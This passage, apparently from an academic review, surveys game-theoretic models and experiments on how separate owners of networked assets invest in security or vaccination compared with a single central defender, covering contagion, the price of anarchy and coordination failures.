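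Acemoglu and colleagues prove a similar result for larger networks in which every node has the same position. Owners always protect too little if the attacker's cost of aiming is high enough, and they protect too much if it is low enough and the cost of protection meets certain conditions. A fall in the cost of aiming can therefore turn underprotection into overprotection, even if the network and the cost of protection stay the same.

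### Strong contagion and the number of defenders

Contagion can also make the race useful. In the earlier example, ten targets are worth 10 each and full protection costs 5 per target. If a successful attack spreads from the first target to each of the others with probability r, and protection stops only direct attacks, an owner still gains by being slightly better protected than the rest. This is because a direct attack is certain to reach the owner's target, while an indirect one is not when r is below 1. The race then ends with all ten owners protecting fully, at a total cost of 50.

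The single defender's choice depends on r. With no protection, the expected loss is 10(1 + 9r), which is more than 50 when r is above about 0.44.

| Chance of spread, r | Total cost with ten owners | Single defender's choice | Single defender's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Protects nothing | 10 |
| 0.2 | 50 | Protects nothing | 28 |
| 0.4 | 50 | Protects nothing | 46 |
| 0.6 | 50 | Protects everything | 50 |

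The owners make the same choice in every row, for the same selfish reason. That choice is wasteful when contagion is weak but optimal when it is strong, because full protection is then worth its cost.

Lou and colleagues simulated networks in which nodes have different positions. Each network had 64 nodes and one of three designs: a square grid, links placed at random, or a few hubs with many links. They divided the nodes among 1 to 64 defenders, using software that minimised the links between different defenders' nodes. The attacker saw the defences and chose one node to attack. A successful attack then spread along each link with a set probability, called the cascade probability.

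Solving such a game exactly is impractical, so the researchers had the defenders take turns choosing their best reply to the others. They ran this process from many starting points and kept the result closest to an equilibrium. They repeated this on 40 samples for each combination of settings.

At cascade probabilities of 0.1 to 0.3, dividing the network made almost no difference until there were many defenders. Welfare then fell sharply, and it was lowest when every node had its own defender. The best plan used little protection, and the separate defenders bought too much. On the grid with a cascade probability of 0.1, a single defender protected nothing, while 64 defenders protected everything. Welfare also fell with fewer defenders on the grid than on the other two designs, probably because the grid is harder to divide without cutting many links.

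With stronger contagion, welfare on all three designs was instead lowest with an intermediate number of defenders, because they bought far too little protection. Protection rose again as the number of defenders increased further, and welfare was close to the optimum with one defender per node.

A defender with one node has a reason to protect it because the attack will then go elsewhere. A defender with sixteen nodes gains less from diversion, since protecting one node may only move the attack to another of its own, or to a neighbour's node from which the damage soon returns. It also ignores the benefit of its protection to other defenders. The nodes that most need protection are often central ones near the borders between defenders, and in some of the simulations with four defenders, nobody found it worthwhile to protect them. A single defender would protect these nodes, and so would 64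 defenders competing to divert attacks from their own nodes.

In the forest-fire model, by contrast, a moderate number of owners did far better than one per cell, because lightning strikes regardless of which cells are weakest and no owner could divert it to another. Lou and colleagues note that their results for weak contagion resemble the earlier ones, since welfare in both cases falls steeply once there are many owners. But the forest owners left too few firebreaks, whereas the defenders of the 64 nodes bought too much protection.

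Simulations on parts of three real power networks gave results most like those for the artificial grid. Too much protection was the main error even when contagion was fairly strong, but only when there were many defenders. Welfare stayed close to the optimum at most levels of division among defenders, and division did less harm than on the artificial grid. The power networks contain several short chains of nodes, each joined to the rest of the network through a single node. That node carried most of the cost of protection, since a failure has to pass through it to reach the chain. When more defenders shared the network, the borders between their areas cut through these chains, and this pattern weakened.

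One defender per node does well under strong contagion because the race leads to nearly full protection in a network that needs it, so this result should not be taken as a general rule. In the two-defender model of Bachrach and colleagues, spending as much as a node is worth only halves the chance that an attack succeeds. A single defender therefore buys little protection even when contagion is strong, and the race is still wasteful at q = 0.8. The simulated defenders also cared only about their own nodes. In Pelliccia's supply network, where owners also depend on a shared middleman, a strategic attacker can lead them to the best plan without any race.

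### Position in the network

Acemoglu and colleagues show that separate owners can protect too much even against a random threat when nodes have different positions in the network. Each owner ignores the benefit to others, so for any given choices by the rest of the network, it protects less than would be best for everyone. But protection choices in their model are substitutes when the threat is random. If one owner protects too little, the others face more danger and may respond by protecting more than they would under a single defender's plan.

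An earlier version of the article, *Network Security and Contagion* (2013), illustrates this with a star of five nodes. Suppose, for illustration, that each node is worth 100, protection costs 30 and works perfectly, and an infection starts at a random node and spreads to every node it can reach through unprotected ones.

| | Centre protected, outer nodes exposed | Outer nodes protected, centre exposed |
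|---|---|---|
| Spending on protection | 30 | 120 |
| Expected losses | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 110 | 140 |

A single defender would protect only the centre. The infection can then destroy an outer node only by starting there, and protecting an outer node would cost 30 to save 20.

Separate owners may instead protect the four outer nodes and leave the centre unprotected. If the centre is unprotected, infections that start there can spread to an outer node, which also faces infections that start at the node itself. Even when the other three outer nodes are protected, its owner expects to lose 40 without protection, and so pays 30 for it. Once all four outer nodes are protected, the centre is in danger only from an infection that starts there. Its owner expects to lose 20 and will not pay 30 to prevent it. The owners therefore spend four times as much as the single defender would, and they have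 fewer infections than at the optimum. Protection does not divert attacks in this case, because no attacker is choosing between the nodes.

The owners could also reach the single defender's plan, which is another equilibrium. If no outer node has protection, every infection will reach an unprotected centre, so its owner will pay 30 to protect it. The outer owners can then rely on the centre's protection. The result depends on which owners expect the others to buy protection.

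Such reversals occur only when protection is strong enough to change neighbours' choices. In their 2016 article, Acemoglu and colleagues analyse networks in which the cost of protection rises so steeply that every owner buys only a little. Against a random threat, every node in these networks has less protection than a single defender would give it. The shortfall is greatest at gatekeepers, the nodes that an infection must pass through to get from one part of the network to another. In a star of five nodes, a single defender would give the centre about 4.2 times as much protection as its owner chooses, and each outer node about 1.8 times as much.

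These ratios reflect what protection is worth to others. If the centre is immune, its owner avoids an otherwise certain infection, and each of the four outer nodes avoids four infections in five. Immunity at an outer node helps the other four only when the infection would have started there. An owner considers how well gatekeepers protect its own node, while a single defender considers how many others each node protects. A uniform subsidy would therefore raise protection in the wrong proportions, even where every owner buys too little.

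Different kinds of security spending can have opposite effects on other firms in the same network. Bono (2026) argues in *The Adversarial Discount*, without a formal proof, that firms overspend on private defence, which sends attackers to other firms, and underspend on sharing threat information, which would help all firms.

The table sets out how the error of separate owners depends on the threat.

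| Threat | Effect of protection on other nodes | Error of separate owners |
|---|---|---|
| Random, nodes in similar positions | Good, because it limits contagion | Too little protection |
| Random, nodes in different positions | Good, because it limits contagion | Too little if all buy only a little; otherwise some nodes may have too much |
| Strategic attacker who aims poorly | Mostly good | Usually too little |
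| Strategic attacker who aims well, weak or no contagion | Mostly bad, because it diverts attack | Too much, especially with one owner per node |
| Strategic attacker who aims well, strong contagion | Both good and bad | Either; in the 64-node simulations, far too little with a middling number of owners and nearly the right amount with one per node |

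## How much separate choice costs, and whether a better plan can be computed

Owners who choose separately may protect too little, too much or the wrong nodes. A single defender is worth having only if the resulting loss is large and the defender can find a better plan. Finding one may be difficult, since a network of 100 nodes has about 10^30 possible plans if each node can be either protected or left exposed.

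### The inoculation game

*Inoculation Strategies for Victims of Viruses* (Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy, 2005) studies how much is lost when nodes choose separately, and whether a better plan can be computed, in a simple game about computer viruses. Each of n nodes can pay C for anti-virus software that makes it immune. A virus then starts at a random node and spreads to every node it can reach through unprotected ones. Each infected node loses L. A component is a group of unprotected nodes that the virus can travel between. The virus starts in a component of k nodes with probability k/n, so each member's expected loss is kL/n.

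An owner therefore buys the software if its node would otherwise be in a component of more than t = Cn/L nodes. In equilibrium, no component has more than t nodes, and any immune node would be in a component of at least t nodes if its owner gave up the software.

A star of 100 nodes shows how bad the result can be. Let L be 100, so that t equals C.

| Cost of software, C | Who buys it in the worst equilibrium | Total cost | Total cost if only the centre is immune | Price of anarchy |
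|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 outer nodes | 1,000 | 109 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 outer nodes | 5,000 | 149 | 34 |
| 99 | One outer node | 9,900 | 198 | 50 |
| 101 | Nobody | 10,000 | 200 | 50 |

When the software costs 99, one outer node may buy it and leave the other 99 nodes in a single component. Each of them expects to lose 99, so none gains by buying the software too. A single defender would protect only the centre, at a total cost of 198.

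Protecting only the centre is also an equilibrium at the first three costs in the table, as it was in the earlier five-node star. At a cost of 101, the software costs more than an infection, so no owner will buy it and the bad outcome is the only equilibrium.

Aspnes and colleagues prove that in the worst case the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the size of the network, which they call unacceptable. In a star of n nodes, it can reach n/2.

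Losses this large occur only when some node has a great many connections. In *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023) prove that the price of anarchy is at most of the order of √(nΔ), where Δ is the largest number of connections of any node. Suppose the network is a ring of 10,000 nodes, so that Δ is 2, and the software costs as much as an infection. If nobody buys it, every node catches the virus, at a total cost of 10,000L. A single defender would protect every hundredth node and reduce the total to 198L. The price of anarchy is therefore about 50, compared with 5,000 for a star of the same size.

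### Which nodes to immunise

A single defender in this game minimises

C × (number of immune nodes) + (L/n) × (sum of k² over all components)

The sizes are squared because each of the k nodes in a component has an expected loss of kL/n. Immunising one node in a component of k reduces the sum of squares by at least 2k − 1. The single defender therefore allows no component larger than (t+1)/2 or 1, whichever is greater. This is about half the size that separate owners tolerate.

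The defender cannot tell from this limit which nodes to choose. Aspnes and colleagues prove that finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard. No known method is fast on every network, and one that was would also give fast solutions to a large class of other hard problems. Finding an equilibrium is much easier, because owners who would gain by changing their choice reach one after at most 2n changes if they change one at a time. But finding the cheapest or the most expensive equilibrium is also NP-hard, so a regulator may be unable to calculate the price of anarchy for a particular network.

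A defender can still compute an approximate solution. If it plans to immunise m nodes, it must choose the m whose removal leaves components with the smallest sum of squared sizes. The algorithm of Aspnes and colleagues looks for sparse cuts, which are small sets of nodes whose removal separates large parts of the network. It may remove more than m nodes, by a factor of the order of log² n, but the resulting sum is within a constant factor of the best that removing m nodes could achieve. The total cost is therefore at most of the order of log² n times the optimum.

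This guarantee is much more useful on large networks than on small ones. If we ignore its constant and take logarithms to base 2, the guaranteed factor, log² n, is 44 for a hundred nodes and about 400 for a million. In a star, the price of anarchy can be 50 for a hundred nodes and 500,000 for a million. On a network of a hundred nodes, the guarantee therefore does not rule out a plan as bad as the worst equilibrium. However, the algorithm may do much better than its guarantee, and the defender can easily calculate a plan's cost before adopting it.

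### What drives the loss

The loss has tighter limits when protection is a matter of degree and each further unit does less good than the one before. Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand (2011) derived limits for this case in *How Bad Are Selfish Investments in Network Security?* Each owner invests until the benefit to that owner of one more unit only equals its cost, but that unit may also reduce other owners' risk. The price of anarchy cannot exceed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio that one more unit at any node would have at the equilibrium, counting its benefit to the whole network. This is because, with diminishing returns, further investments by a single defender of the whole network can only become less valuable.

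One version of their model assumes that a node's risk depends on a weighted sum of everyone's investments. If a unit costs every owner the same, the price of anarchy is at most

1 + the sum of β_ki over all other nodes i

for the node k where this is largest. Here β_ki is the value to node i of a unit invested by node k, relative to a unit that node i invests itself. If a node's investment is worth half as much to each of four neighbours as their own, and no node has more influence than that, the limit is 3, whatever the size of the network.

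In a second version, pairs of nodes send each other harmful traffic, such as spam or viruses, and investment at either end works equally well against traffic in both directions. The limit on the price of anarchy then depends on how unequal the harm is between the two nodes in a pair. If both nodes in every pair suffer equal harm, an owner's investment benefits its partners as much as it benefits the owner. The owner ignores the partners' half of the benefit, and the price of anarchy is at most 2, however many nodes there are.

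These limits do not apply to the inoculation game, because protection there does not have diminishing returns. The first immune node on a ring protects little more than itself, but a second on the opposite side splits the ring in two, so an infection can reach only about half of it.

Even where the limits apply, the actual loss may be much smaller. In the earlier example of ten owners who could buy protection at 0.5 per unit, each unit protected everyone equally, so the limit was 10. Their total cost was 5.35 in equilibrium and 2.00 at the optimum, so the price of anarchy was 2.7.

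### Two case studies

*Optimal and Game-Theoretic Deployment of Security Investments in Interdependent Assets* (Hota, Clements and colleagues, 2016) models two systems, based on industry guidelines and scenarios, to see how much separate choice might raise losses in practice. An attacker moves from one asset to the next, and each step succeeds with a certain probability. The chance of losing an asset is the attacker's chance of reaching it by the route most likely to succeed. Spending x on defending a step multiplies the attacker's chance of success at that step by e^(−x). Each owner spends a fixed budget to minimise its own expected losses.

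The first system is an industrial control system with two owners. Each owner has a control network and three remote terminal units, which connect the network to equipment in the field. The owners share a corporate network and buy their terminal units from the same vendor, so a weakness in the corporate network or the vendor's units can endanger both owners. An attacker who takes over a control network also gets its terminal units, and no spending can prevent this.

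Hota and colleagues kept the total budget at 20 and varied the first owner's share from nothing to half. When the shares were very unequal, separate defence led to much larger expected losses than the best use of the same budget. As the shares became more equal, the losses approached the optimum. The pattern was similar with 30 terminal units per owner and a total budget of 40.

When budgets were unequal, losses were lower if each owner could also spend on the other's part of the system. A smaller example shows why a selfish owner would do this. Suppose A and B each have equipment worth 100. An attacker can reach B's equipment only through B's gateway, but can reach A's through either A's or B's gateway. Without any spending, every attack succeeds. The owners have 4 units of money between them, and the table shows their total expected losses.

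| Budgets of A and B | Each defends only its own gateway | Each may defend either gateway |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 200 | 27 |
| 3 and 1 | 74 | 27 |
| 2 and 2 | 27 | 27 |

If A has the whole budget and spends it all on its own gateway, the attacker comes through B's gateway, and A still loses everything. So A does best by spending 2 units on each gateway, which also protects B's equipment. A single defender would split the budget the same way.

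The second system combines solar panels with electric vehicle charging equipment, and comes from a list of failure scenarios by an American electricity-sector cybersecurity organisation. One owner protects the solar panels and the other the charging equipment, but both suffer an extra loss if either part fails. Hota and colleagues gave the first owner between 25 and 45 per cent of the total budget. Again, the owners' losses were not much above the optimum when their budgets were similar, and further above it when one budget was much smaller.

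These results probably understate the losses from separate choice. The budgets are fixed, as in Pelliccia's supply network, so no owner has a reason to free ride, and the studies measure only the loss from spending a given sum in the wrong places. They also consider only two owners, and the equilibria they report may not be the worst ones.

### Plans that a computer can find

The best plan in these case studies was easy to compute because it solves a convex optimisation problem. In such a problem, any plan that no small change can improve is the best plan, so a computer can start from any plan and keep improving it. In the inoculation game, however, this method can get stuck at a poor plan that the defender could improve only by rearranging many immune nodes at once.

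Hota and colleagues could guarantee less for owners who choose separately. They prove that an equilibrium exists, but not that the owners will reach one by repeatedly adjusting to each other's choices, although the owners did in every experiment.

*Computing Optimal Security Strategies in Networked Domains* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2012) describes a model in which the best plan is also easy to compute. A single defender can protect each node part of the time, and a strategic attacker knows how often each is protected but not when.

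Suppose a successful attack would cost 100 in total on node A and 60 on node B, and full protection costs 50 per node. Protecting neither node costs 100, since the attacker chooses A. Protecting both also costs 100, and protecting only A costs 110, because the attacker then chooses B. But if the defender protects A 40 per cent of the time, an attack on A causes an expected loss of 60, the same as an attack on B. Adding the expected protection cost of 20 brings the total to 80, less than under any plan that always protects the same nodes.

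For larger networks, Letchford and Vorobeychik use linear programming, a standard method for problems in which the goal and all the constraints are weighted sums. For each node, a linear program finds the defender's best set of probabilities among those that would lead the attacker to choose that node. The defender then adopts the best of these solutions. A single larger program can also do all of this.

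This works because Letchford and Vorobeychik assume that the chance of damage spreading from an attacked node to any other depends only on the protection at the attacked node. They can then simulate the spread from each node in advance and calculate the total loss that a successful attack there would cause. Without the assumption, that loss would depend on the protection of every node, and there would be too many combinations to calculate. Vorobeychik explains the assumption as treating defence against outside threats separately from defence against threats already inside the network. The baggage model similarly assumes that an airline's screening does nothing about transferred bags.

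The assumption also excludes some of the best reasons for having a single defender. Under it, protecting the centre of a star would not stop an infection from passing through, so the method cannot find the separators and transversals discussed earlier. It suits networks with strong outer defences and weak internal ones.

Within that limit, the method can handle large networks. Letchford and Vorobeychik solved the problem in under an hour for a map of 6,474 of the separately run networks that make up the internet, with 13,233 links between them. They also tested simpler rules with the same budget. When protection was expensive, protecting the most connected nodes first was much worse than the optimum, but prioritising the nodes where an attack would do most harm, and allowing partial protection, was about 4 per cent worse.

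In random networks of 100 nodes, losses jumped once the average number of connections per node rose above one, because damage could then spread much further. As the networks became denser, the defender eventually spent less on protection, because protecting everything was too expensive and protecting only part did little good.

The problem becomes NP-hard again if the attacker can strike any combination of nodes at once, since even choosing the best attack is then NP-hard.

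### When owners choose their connections

The inoculation game takes the network as given, but owners may also choose whom to connect to. Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich (2025), in *Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack*, study a game in which each of n agents can buy links to others and pay to be immune. An attacker then infects one agent, and the infection spreads along links between unprotected agents, destroying every agent it reaches. Each surviving agent gains 1 for every survivor it can still reach, including itself.

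Total welfare cannot exceed n², which would require every agent to survive, stay connected and pay nothing. Doubez and colleagues prove that any equilibrium with at least one link and one immune node falls short of this limit by at most a constant multiple of n. This holds whether the attacker strikes at random, tries to infect as many nodes as possible, or tries to minimise welfare. For the first two cases, earlier work had allowed a shortfall of the order of n^(5/3). With a thousand agents and ignoring constants, the earlier bound allows a shortfall of 100,000 out of a possible million, and the new bound allows 1,000.

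This result looks much better than the one for the inoculation game, where separate choice can multiply costs by n/2, but part of the difference comes from the measure. The n² term is the value of being connected, which soon far exceeds any spending on links or protection. If a thousand agents each wasted 20 on protection, the total loss of 20,000 would be only 2 per cent of the maximum welfare, even though they might be spending many times what they needed to. Doubez and colleagues point out that the earlier results would look far from tight if the model counted only costs.

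The result also excludes the equilibrium in which nobody buys a link and total welfare is at most proportional to n. It does not hold for every attacker, either. Doubez and colleagues construct one that can reduce welfare to a similar level even when agents do connect. This attacker does more damage than one that aims to minimise welfare, because agents anticipate the attacker's aims when they choose their links.

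Links can also divert attacks. In one of their examples, an agent would pay almost 9 for a link to a node that the attacker is then certain to destroy. The link makes that node's group the more damaging target, so the attacker spares another node that the agent needs to reach the rest of the network.

### Predicting what owners will do

A regulator who leaves protection to the owners needs to compute equilibria as well as optimal plans, for example to predict how every owner would respond to a subsidy. The usual method is to let simulated owners adjust to one another in repeated rounds until their choices settle. In the most difficult of the three models that Nowrouzi and colleagues tested, the choices had still not settled after 5,000 rounds in 22 per cent of games with 100 owners.

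Nowrouzi and colleagues trained neural networks on thousands of solved games to predict the equilibrium directly. On new games with up to 200 owners, the average error was below 0.5 per cent in the two simpler models and below 2 per cent in the most difficult. On a graphics processor, the predictions were 25 to 43 times faster than the usual method. That method takes only about a tenth of a second per game when it works, so the extra speed matters mainly to a regulator who wants to test thousands of possible changes.

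Predictions about the effect of such changes were less accurate, with errors of 2 to 7 per cent for a change in an owner's costs. For a change in the strength of a link, errors were 11 to 17 per cent in most cases and up to 31 per cent in the worst. The training games were limited to those that the usual method could solve, and almost every owner in them bought some protection. The results therefore provide little evidence about games with no stable outcome or with owners who free ride completely.

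### Firms that endanger many others

In some models, both the equilibrium and the best plan follow directly from the shape of the network. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) analyses cyber attacks on financial firms carried out with AI agents, which are AI systems that can act on their own. Each firm chooses a level of prevention between 0 and 1, and a breach at one firm can spread to others.

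A firm's Katz centrality measures how far a breach there could spread:

z = 1 + t × (routes of one step) + t² × (routes of two steps) + …

where t is the strength of contagion along each link. Let M be the same sum restricted to routes that lead back to the firm itself. The firm's own best level of prevention is proportional to M, while the best level for the whole system is proportional to z. The difference is the firm's reach to others, so the firms that endanger the most others fall furthest short.

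In this model, a firm's best choice does not depend on what the others do, because the model adds up the harm from every route in full. Persuading a few firms to act would therefore not tip the rest into acting. Adding up harm this way also rules out tipping in Heal and Kunreuther's general model.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the result with 200 firms, each linked to six others on average. A firm choosing for itself sets prevention only slightly above 0.125, which is on average about 0.31 below the best level. Requiring each firm to meet its best level reduces expected harm by 39 per cent, but the parameters imply that the total of expected harm and prevention costs falls by only about 14 per cent, which corresponds to a price of anarchy of about 1.16. The parameters are illustrative, not drawn from data on real firms.

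Nagaraj and Lee recommend setting each firm's minimum according to its centrality, which requires a map of the whole network. In their example, however, a regulator could get nearly nine-tenths of the saving by requiring every firm to meet the same level, about 0.44. The firms in this network have fairly similar reach, and a uniform rule would do less well in a network with a few dominant firms.

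## How people choose protection in experiments

In the models, owners calculate their own expected costs and ignore everyone else's. Experimenters can test this assumption by paying people according to the outcome of a small protection game. If people free ride less than predicted, letting owners choose separately does less harm than in the models. But people may also fail to coordinate or misjudge risk, and a person defending the whole network could misjudge risk too.

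### Free riding in vaccination games

In *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, Ibuka, Li and colleagues (2014) had 269 students play 24 rounds of a game in groups of eight to ten. Each student started with 2,000 points, worth $10. A vaccine cost 20 or 60 points and halved both the chance of infection and the loss from it. If infected, unvaccinated "young" players lost 100 points and unvaccinated "elderly" players lost 150 or 400. An unvaccinated player's chance of infection fell to 10 per cent once a fifth of the group had the vaccine in the low-risk version, or seven-tenths in the high-risk version.

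Ibuka and colleagues do not state an equilibrium, but their payoffs imply one. In a group of ten, players who cared only about their own expected points would stop vaccinating once two or three had done so in the low-risk version, and seven or eight in the high-risk version. The students vaccinated 40 per cent of the time at low risk, which is more than predicted, and 67 per cent of the time at high risk, which is about as much as predicted or slightly less.

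Ibuka and colleagues found that players free rode, but only mildly. In the high-risk version, a self-interested player in a group of ten would vaccinate if six others did and refuse if eight did. But the estimated chance of vaccinating fell only from 83 per cent when nobody else had vaccinated in the previous round to 57 per cent when everyone had. This may be partly because the costs and risks changed every three rounds, so the previous round was sometimes a poor guide.

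In *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, Lim and Zhang (2020) compared players' choices with an exact prediction. They had 384 students in Hong Kong play 20 rounds in groups of eight, with new groups each round. Each player began every round with 80 units of money and could buy complete protection for 5. If enough players bought it, the group reached herd immunity and nobody became infected. The instructions called the vaccine a "shield" and did not mention disease.

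In some equilibria of this game, exactly enough people vaccinate and the rest free ride, but strangers with identical payoffs have no obvious way to decide who vaccinates. Lim and Zhang therefore predict the equilibrium in which everyone vaccinates with the same probability.

| Loss if infected | Vaccinations needed for herd immunity | Share vaccinating: predicted | Share vaccinating: observed | Groups reaching herd immunity: predicted | Groups reaching herd immunity: observed |
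|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 of 8 | 0% | 24% | 0% | 9% |
| 40 | 4 of 8 | 52% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
| 16 | 6 of 8 | 68% | 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 80 | 6 of 8 | 89% | 74% | 95% | 67% |

People vaccinated more than predicted when self-interest gave them no reason to, and less than predicted when it gave them a strong one. In the last row, the average hides how often groups fell short of herd immunity. Groups bought 5.9 vaccinations on average, almost exactly the six that a single defender would buy, yet a third of them didn't reach herd immunity. If eight people each vaccinate independently with a probability of 74 per cent, at least six will do so about 66 per cent of the time, which is close to the two-thirds of groups that did reach it. Having five vaccinations instead of six raises a group's total expected cost from 30 to 105.

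Most of the loss in that version therefore came from poor coordination rather than too little willingness to pay. A single defender could avoid it by naming six people. Members of a lasting group might also settle into roles over time, but these students could not because their groups changed every round.

Lim and Zhang conclude that compulsory vaccination is unnecessary if the benefit to each person is large enough relative to the cost. Their theory supports this in the limit, but voluntary choice still failed one time in three in the last row, where an infection cost sixteen times as much as the vaccine.

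### Vaccination as an obligation

People may choose more protection than self-interest requires because they feel obliged to. Korn, Böhm and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Vaccination as a social contract* with an online game called I-Vax. Players start with 100 points and lose 50 if infected. Those who vaccinate lose 10 points and have a 45 per cent chance of losing another 15 to side effects, for an average loss of 16.75. In equilibrium, half the players vaccinate, and the average expected loss per player is about 17 points. At the social optimum, 67 per cent vaccinate, the disease disappears, and the average expected loss falls to about 11 points.

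In the first of Korn and colleagues' experiments, most participants vaccinated. In the fourth, so many vaccinated that 1,558 people had to complete the game, instead of the planned 448, before enough had refused for a comparison.

The experiments mainly tested how players treated one another. In the first three, with 1,032 participants in the analysis, each person divided money with a stranger before the game, and again afterwards with people whose vaccination choice they knew. Players who had vaccinated gave less to those who had not, while players who had refused the vaccine made less of a distinction. Whether the other person belonged to the same group made no clear difference.

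Korn and colleagues see this as evidence of a social contract, in which people who comply penalise those who don't. The fourth experiment, with 1,212 participants in the analysis, complicates that interpretation. For some players, the vaccine protected no one else, and for some, the choice was labelled only "option A". Neither change affected the loss of generosity, so it cannot be only a response to the harm that refusing does to others. But when the choice was about vaccination, the effect was stronger among people who considered vaccination a moral duty.

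Treating people less generously because they did not vaccinate works like a small fine that no regulator has to set. But participants played the game once and learned about one another's choices only afterwards, so the experiments do not show whether expecting this penalty makes people more likely to vaccinate.

### Random losses weaken cooperation

In security, unlike many other shared problems, careless people often escape harm. Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (2009), with 520 participants, mostly students. Participants played ten rounds with one partner and then switched to another. Protection cost 12 units of play money. In one version the losses were certain, and each player lost 10 if only one of them protected and 16 if neither did. These payoffs made the game a prisoner's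 dilemma.

In the other versions, a player without protection had a 20, 40 or 60 per cent chance of causing a loss to both players. Kunreuther and colleagues adjusted the size of the loss to keep the expected costs nearly the same. In every version, the equilibrium was for neither player to invest in protection.

| Version | Share of choices to protect |
|---|---|
| Certain losses | 57% |
| 60% chance, loss of 19 | 41% |
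| 40% chance, loss of 25 | 31% |
| 20% chance, loss of 50 | 26% |

People free rode less than predicted in every condition, but the gap narrowed as losses became rarer and larger. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Terrorist attacks and major failures are far rarer than one in five, so the cooperation people showed when losses were certain may help little against them.

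The figures may also overstate how often strangers would protect in a single encounter. Partners stayed together for ten rounds, so each had a reason to encourage the other to protect. When losses were certain, experienced players protected much less in the last two rounds, when little future cooperation was left to preserve. The stakes were also low for most participants, because only one randomly chosen pair in each session received its winnings from a game.

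Players whose losses were random reacted to luck as well as to their partner. If they had not protected, a loss raised their odds of protecting in the next round by roughly 40 to 70 per cent, even though they learned nothing new about the probabilities from it. An unprotected player who escaped a loss had less reason to change, and seemed less likely to return a partner's cooperation.

### Failing to reach the good equilibrium

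In those games, no protection was the only equilibrium. *Interdependent security experiments* (Shafran, 2010) reports on a coordination game, in which full protection is also an equilibrium. The 95 students played in groups of five or seven. In the basic version, seven players each received 30 cents a round, could lose 24 cents, and could buy protection for 4 cents. The chance of a loss was 40 per cent if nobody bought protection and 8 per cent if everyone did.

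Protection was worthwhile for a player only if at least five of the other six also bought it. Even then, protection raised expected earnings by less than a cent, while a player who protected alone gave up 3.5 cents. The students protected about 37 per cent of the time in this version. Across all versions, groups reached one of the two equilibria in only about 3 per cent of the first 15 rounds, and they did not move towards either.

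The groups thus avoided the worst equilibrium but gained little. If three of seven players protect, the group gets less than a tenth of the benefit of full protection. A single defender who calculated correctly would protect all seven.

Shafran also found that unprotected players were about 9 percentage points more likely to protect after suffering a loss, but no more likely to do so after a round in which the others' choices had made protection worthwhile. Groups reached an equilibrium in 10 per cent of rounds when Shafran made both options free but kept the expected payoffs the same, and in 4 per cent when protection had a cost again. Having to weigh a certain cost against a possible loss therefore seems to have made coordination harder.

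Shafran tried two subsidies. The first halved the cost of protection, which raised its use by about 26 percentage points. The second gave free protection to two of the seven players, who were assumed to be protected while five students played the other roles. Protection among the students rose by only 6 to 9 points, which may have been chance. If the two players with free protection are counted, the two subsidies bought about the same amount of protection per dollar.

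The second subsidy did not tip the game because securing two players was not enough. Each of the five remaining students still needed three of the other four to protect before protection was worthwhile. A fair test of tipping would have secured five players and observed whether the other two chose to protect.

Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, also found widespread coordination failure when players chose at the same time. Players coordinated on protection more often when their own investment could prevent the largest single threat to them. This fits the theory, since the value of such an investment depends less on what others do.

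### Leaders and communication

Letting players choose when to move also improved coordination in the experiment by Hess and colleagues. A player who moves early reduces the others' doubt about what that player will do, as an airline does when it publicly commits to screening. No authority has to choose the leader or force anyone to follow.

In coordination games where the gain from success is small compared with the loss when others put in less effort, a leader who suggests a level of effort or sets an example can sometimes prevent a group from failing. But neither kind of leader is enough to rescue a group that has already settled on low effort. A regulator may therefore do better to organise commitments before a network has a history of carelessness.

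Seeing what others have done does not necessarily make people choose protection more often either. In one set of the random-loss games run by Kunreuther and colleagues, players learned their partner's choice after every round. In another, they had to infer it from the losses, which was often impossible. Players chose protection 31 per cent of the time with full information and 35 per cent without it. Those with full information were more likely to return a partner's cooperation, but they could also see when their partner had not cooperated.

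Direct communication may achieve little against an attacker who adapts. *Coping with Digital Extortion* describes experiments on ransomware, in which an attacker demands money from victims, including one version where the defenders could talk by text chat. The attacker can lower the ransom in response to greater investment or refusals to pay, which makes it difficult for measures such as chat to raise investment much. This is weaker evidence about airlines or flats in one building, where the danger stays the same when the owners start to talk.

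### Would one person do better?

A single defender does not have to guess what other owners will do, so it avoids the coordination failures in Shafran's game. But a human defender may still overreact to recent losses. Players did so in both security experiments with random losses described above, and students in Ibuka and colleagues' game vaccinated more after catching the disease in earlier rounds.

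A central defender might have an advantage here because it sees more incidents. If each node has a 1 per cent chance of an incident each year, an owner of one node will see about one in a century, while a defender of a hundred nodes will see about one a year. Seeing more incidents might keep the defender from becoming complacent, but it might also lead the defender to keep moving protection to whichever node had the most recent incident. The defender's mistakes would also affect the whole network.

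People also make mistakes about where to put protection. In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) study how people distribute defences over a map of possible attack routes when they must protect one critical node. They warn that biases lead to poor choices, which are especially harmful if that node is essential infrastructure. In *Morshed*, Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020) use a model and empirical evidence to show that biased people allocate security spending in interdependent systems worse than rational people would.

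Authority over the whole network helps a defender only if they recognise which step matters most. Suppose an attacker can enter through either of two gateways but must then pass the same checkpoint to reach the critical node. As in the case studies by Hota and colleagues, spending x on a step multiplies the attacker's chance of success there by e^(−x). A defender who puts all 3 available units on the checkpoint leaves the attacker a 5 per cent chance of reaching the node. Spreading the units evenly over the two gateways and the checkpoint may feel safer, but it raises that chance to 14 per cent.

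In practice, a committee often makes the central decision. In *Group Cooperation under Uncertainty*, Gong, Baron and Kunreuther compared individuals with three-person groups in an experiment with 202 participants. Each player, whether a person or a group, was paired with another of the same kind. Protection cost 45 and a loss cost 100. An unprotected player had an expected loss of 40 if the other player protected and 52 if neither did. A player that protected alone had an expected cost of 65. In another version, these amounts were certain. The equilibrium was again no protection.

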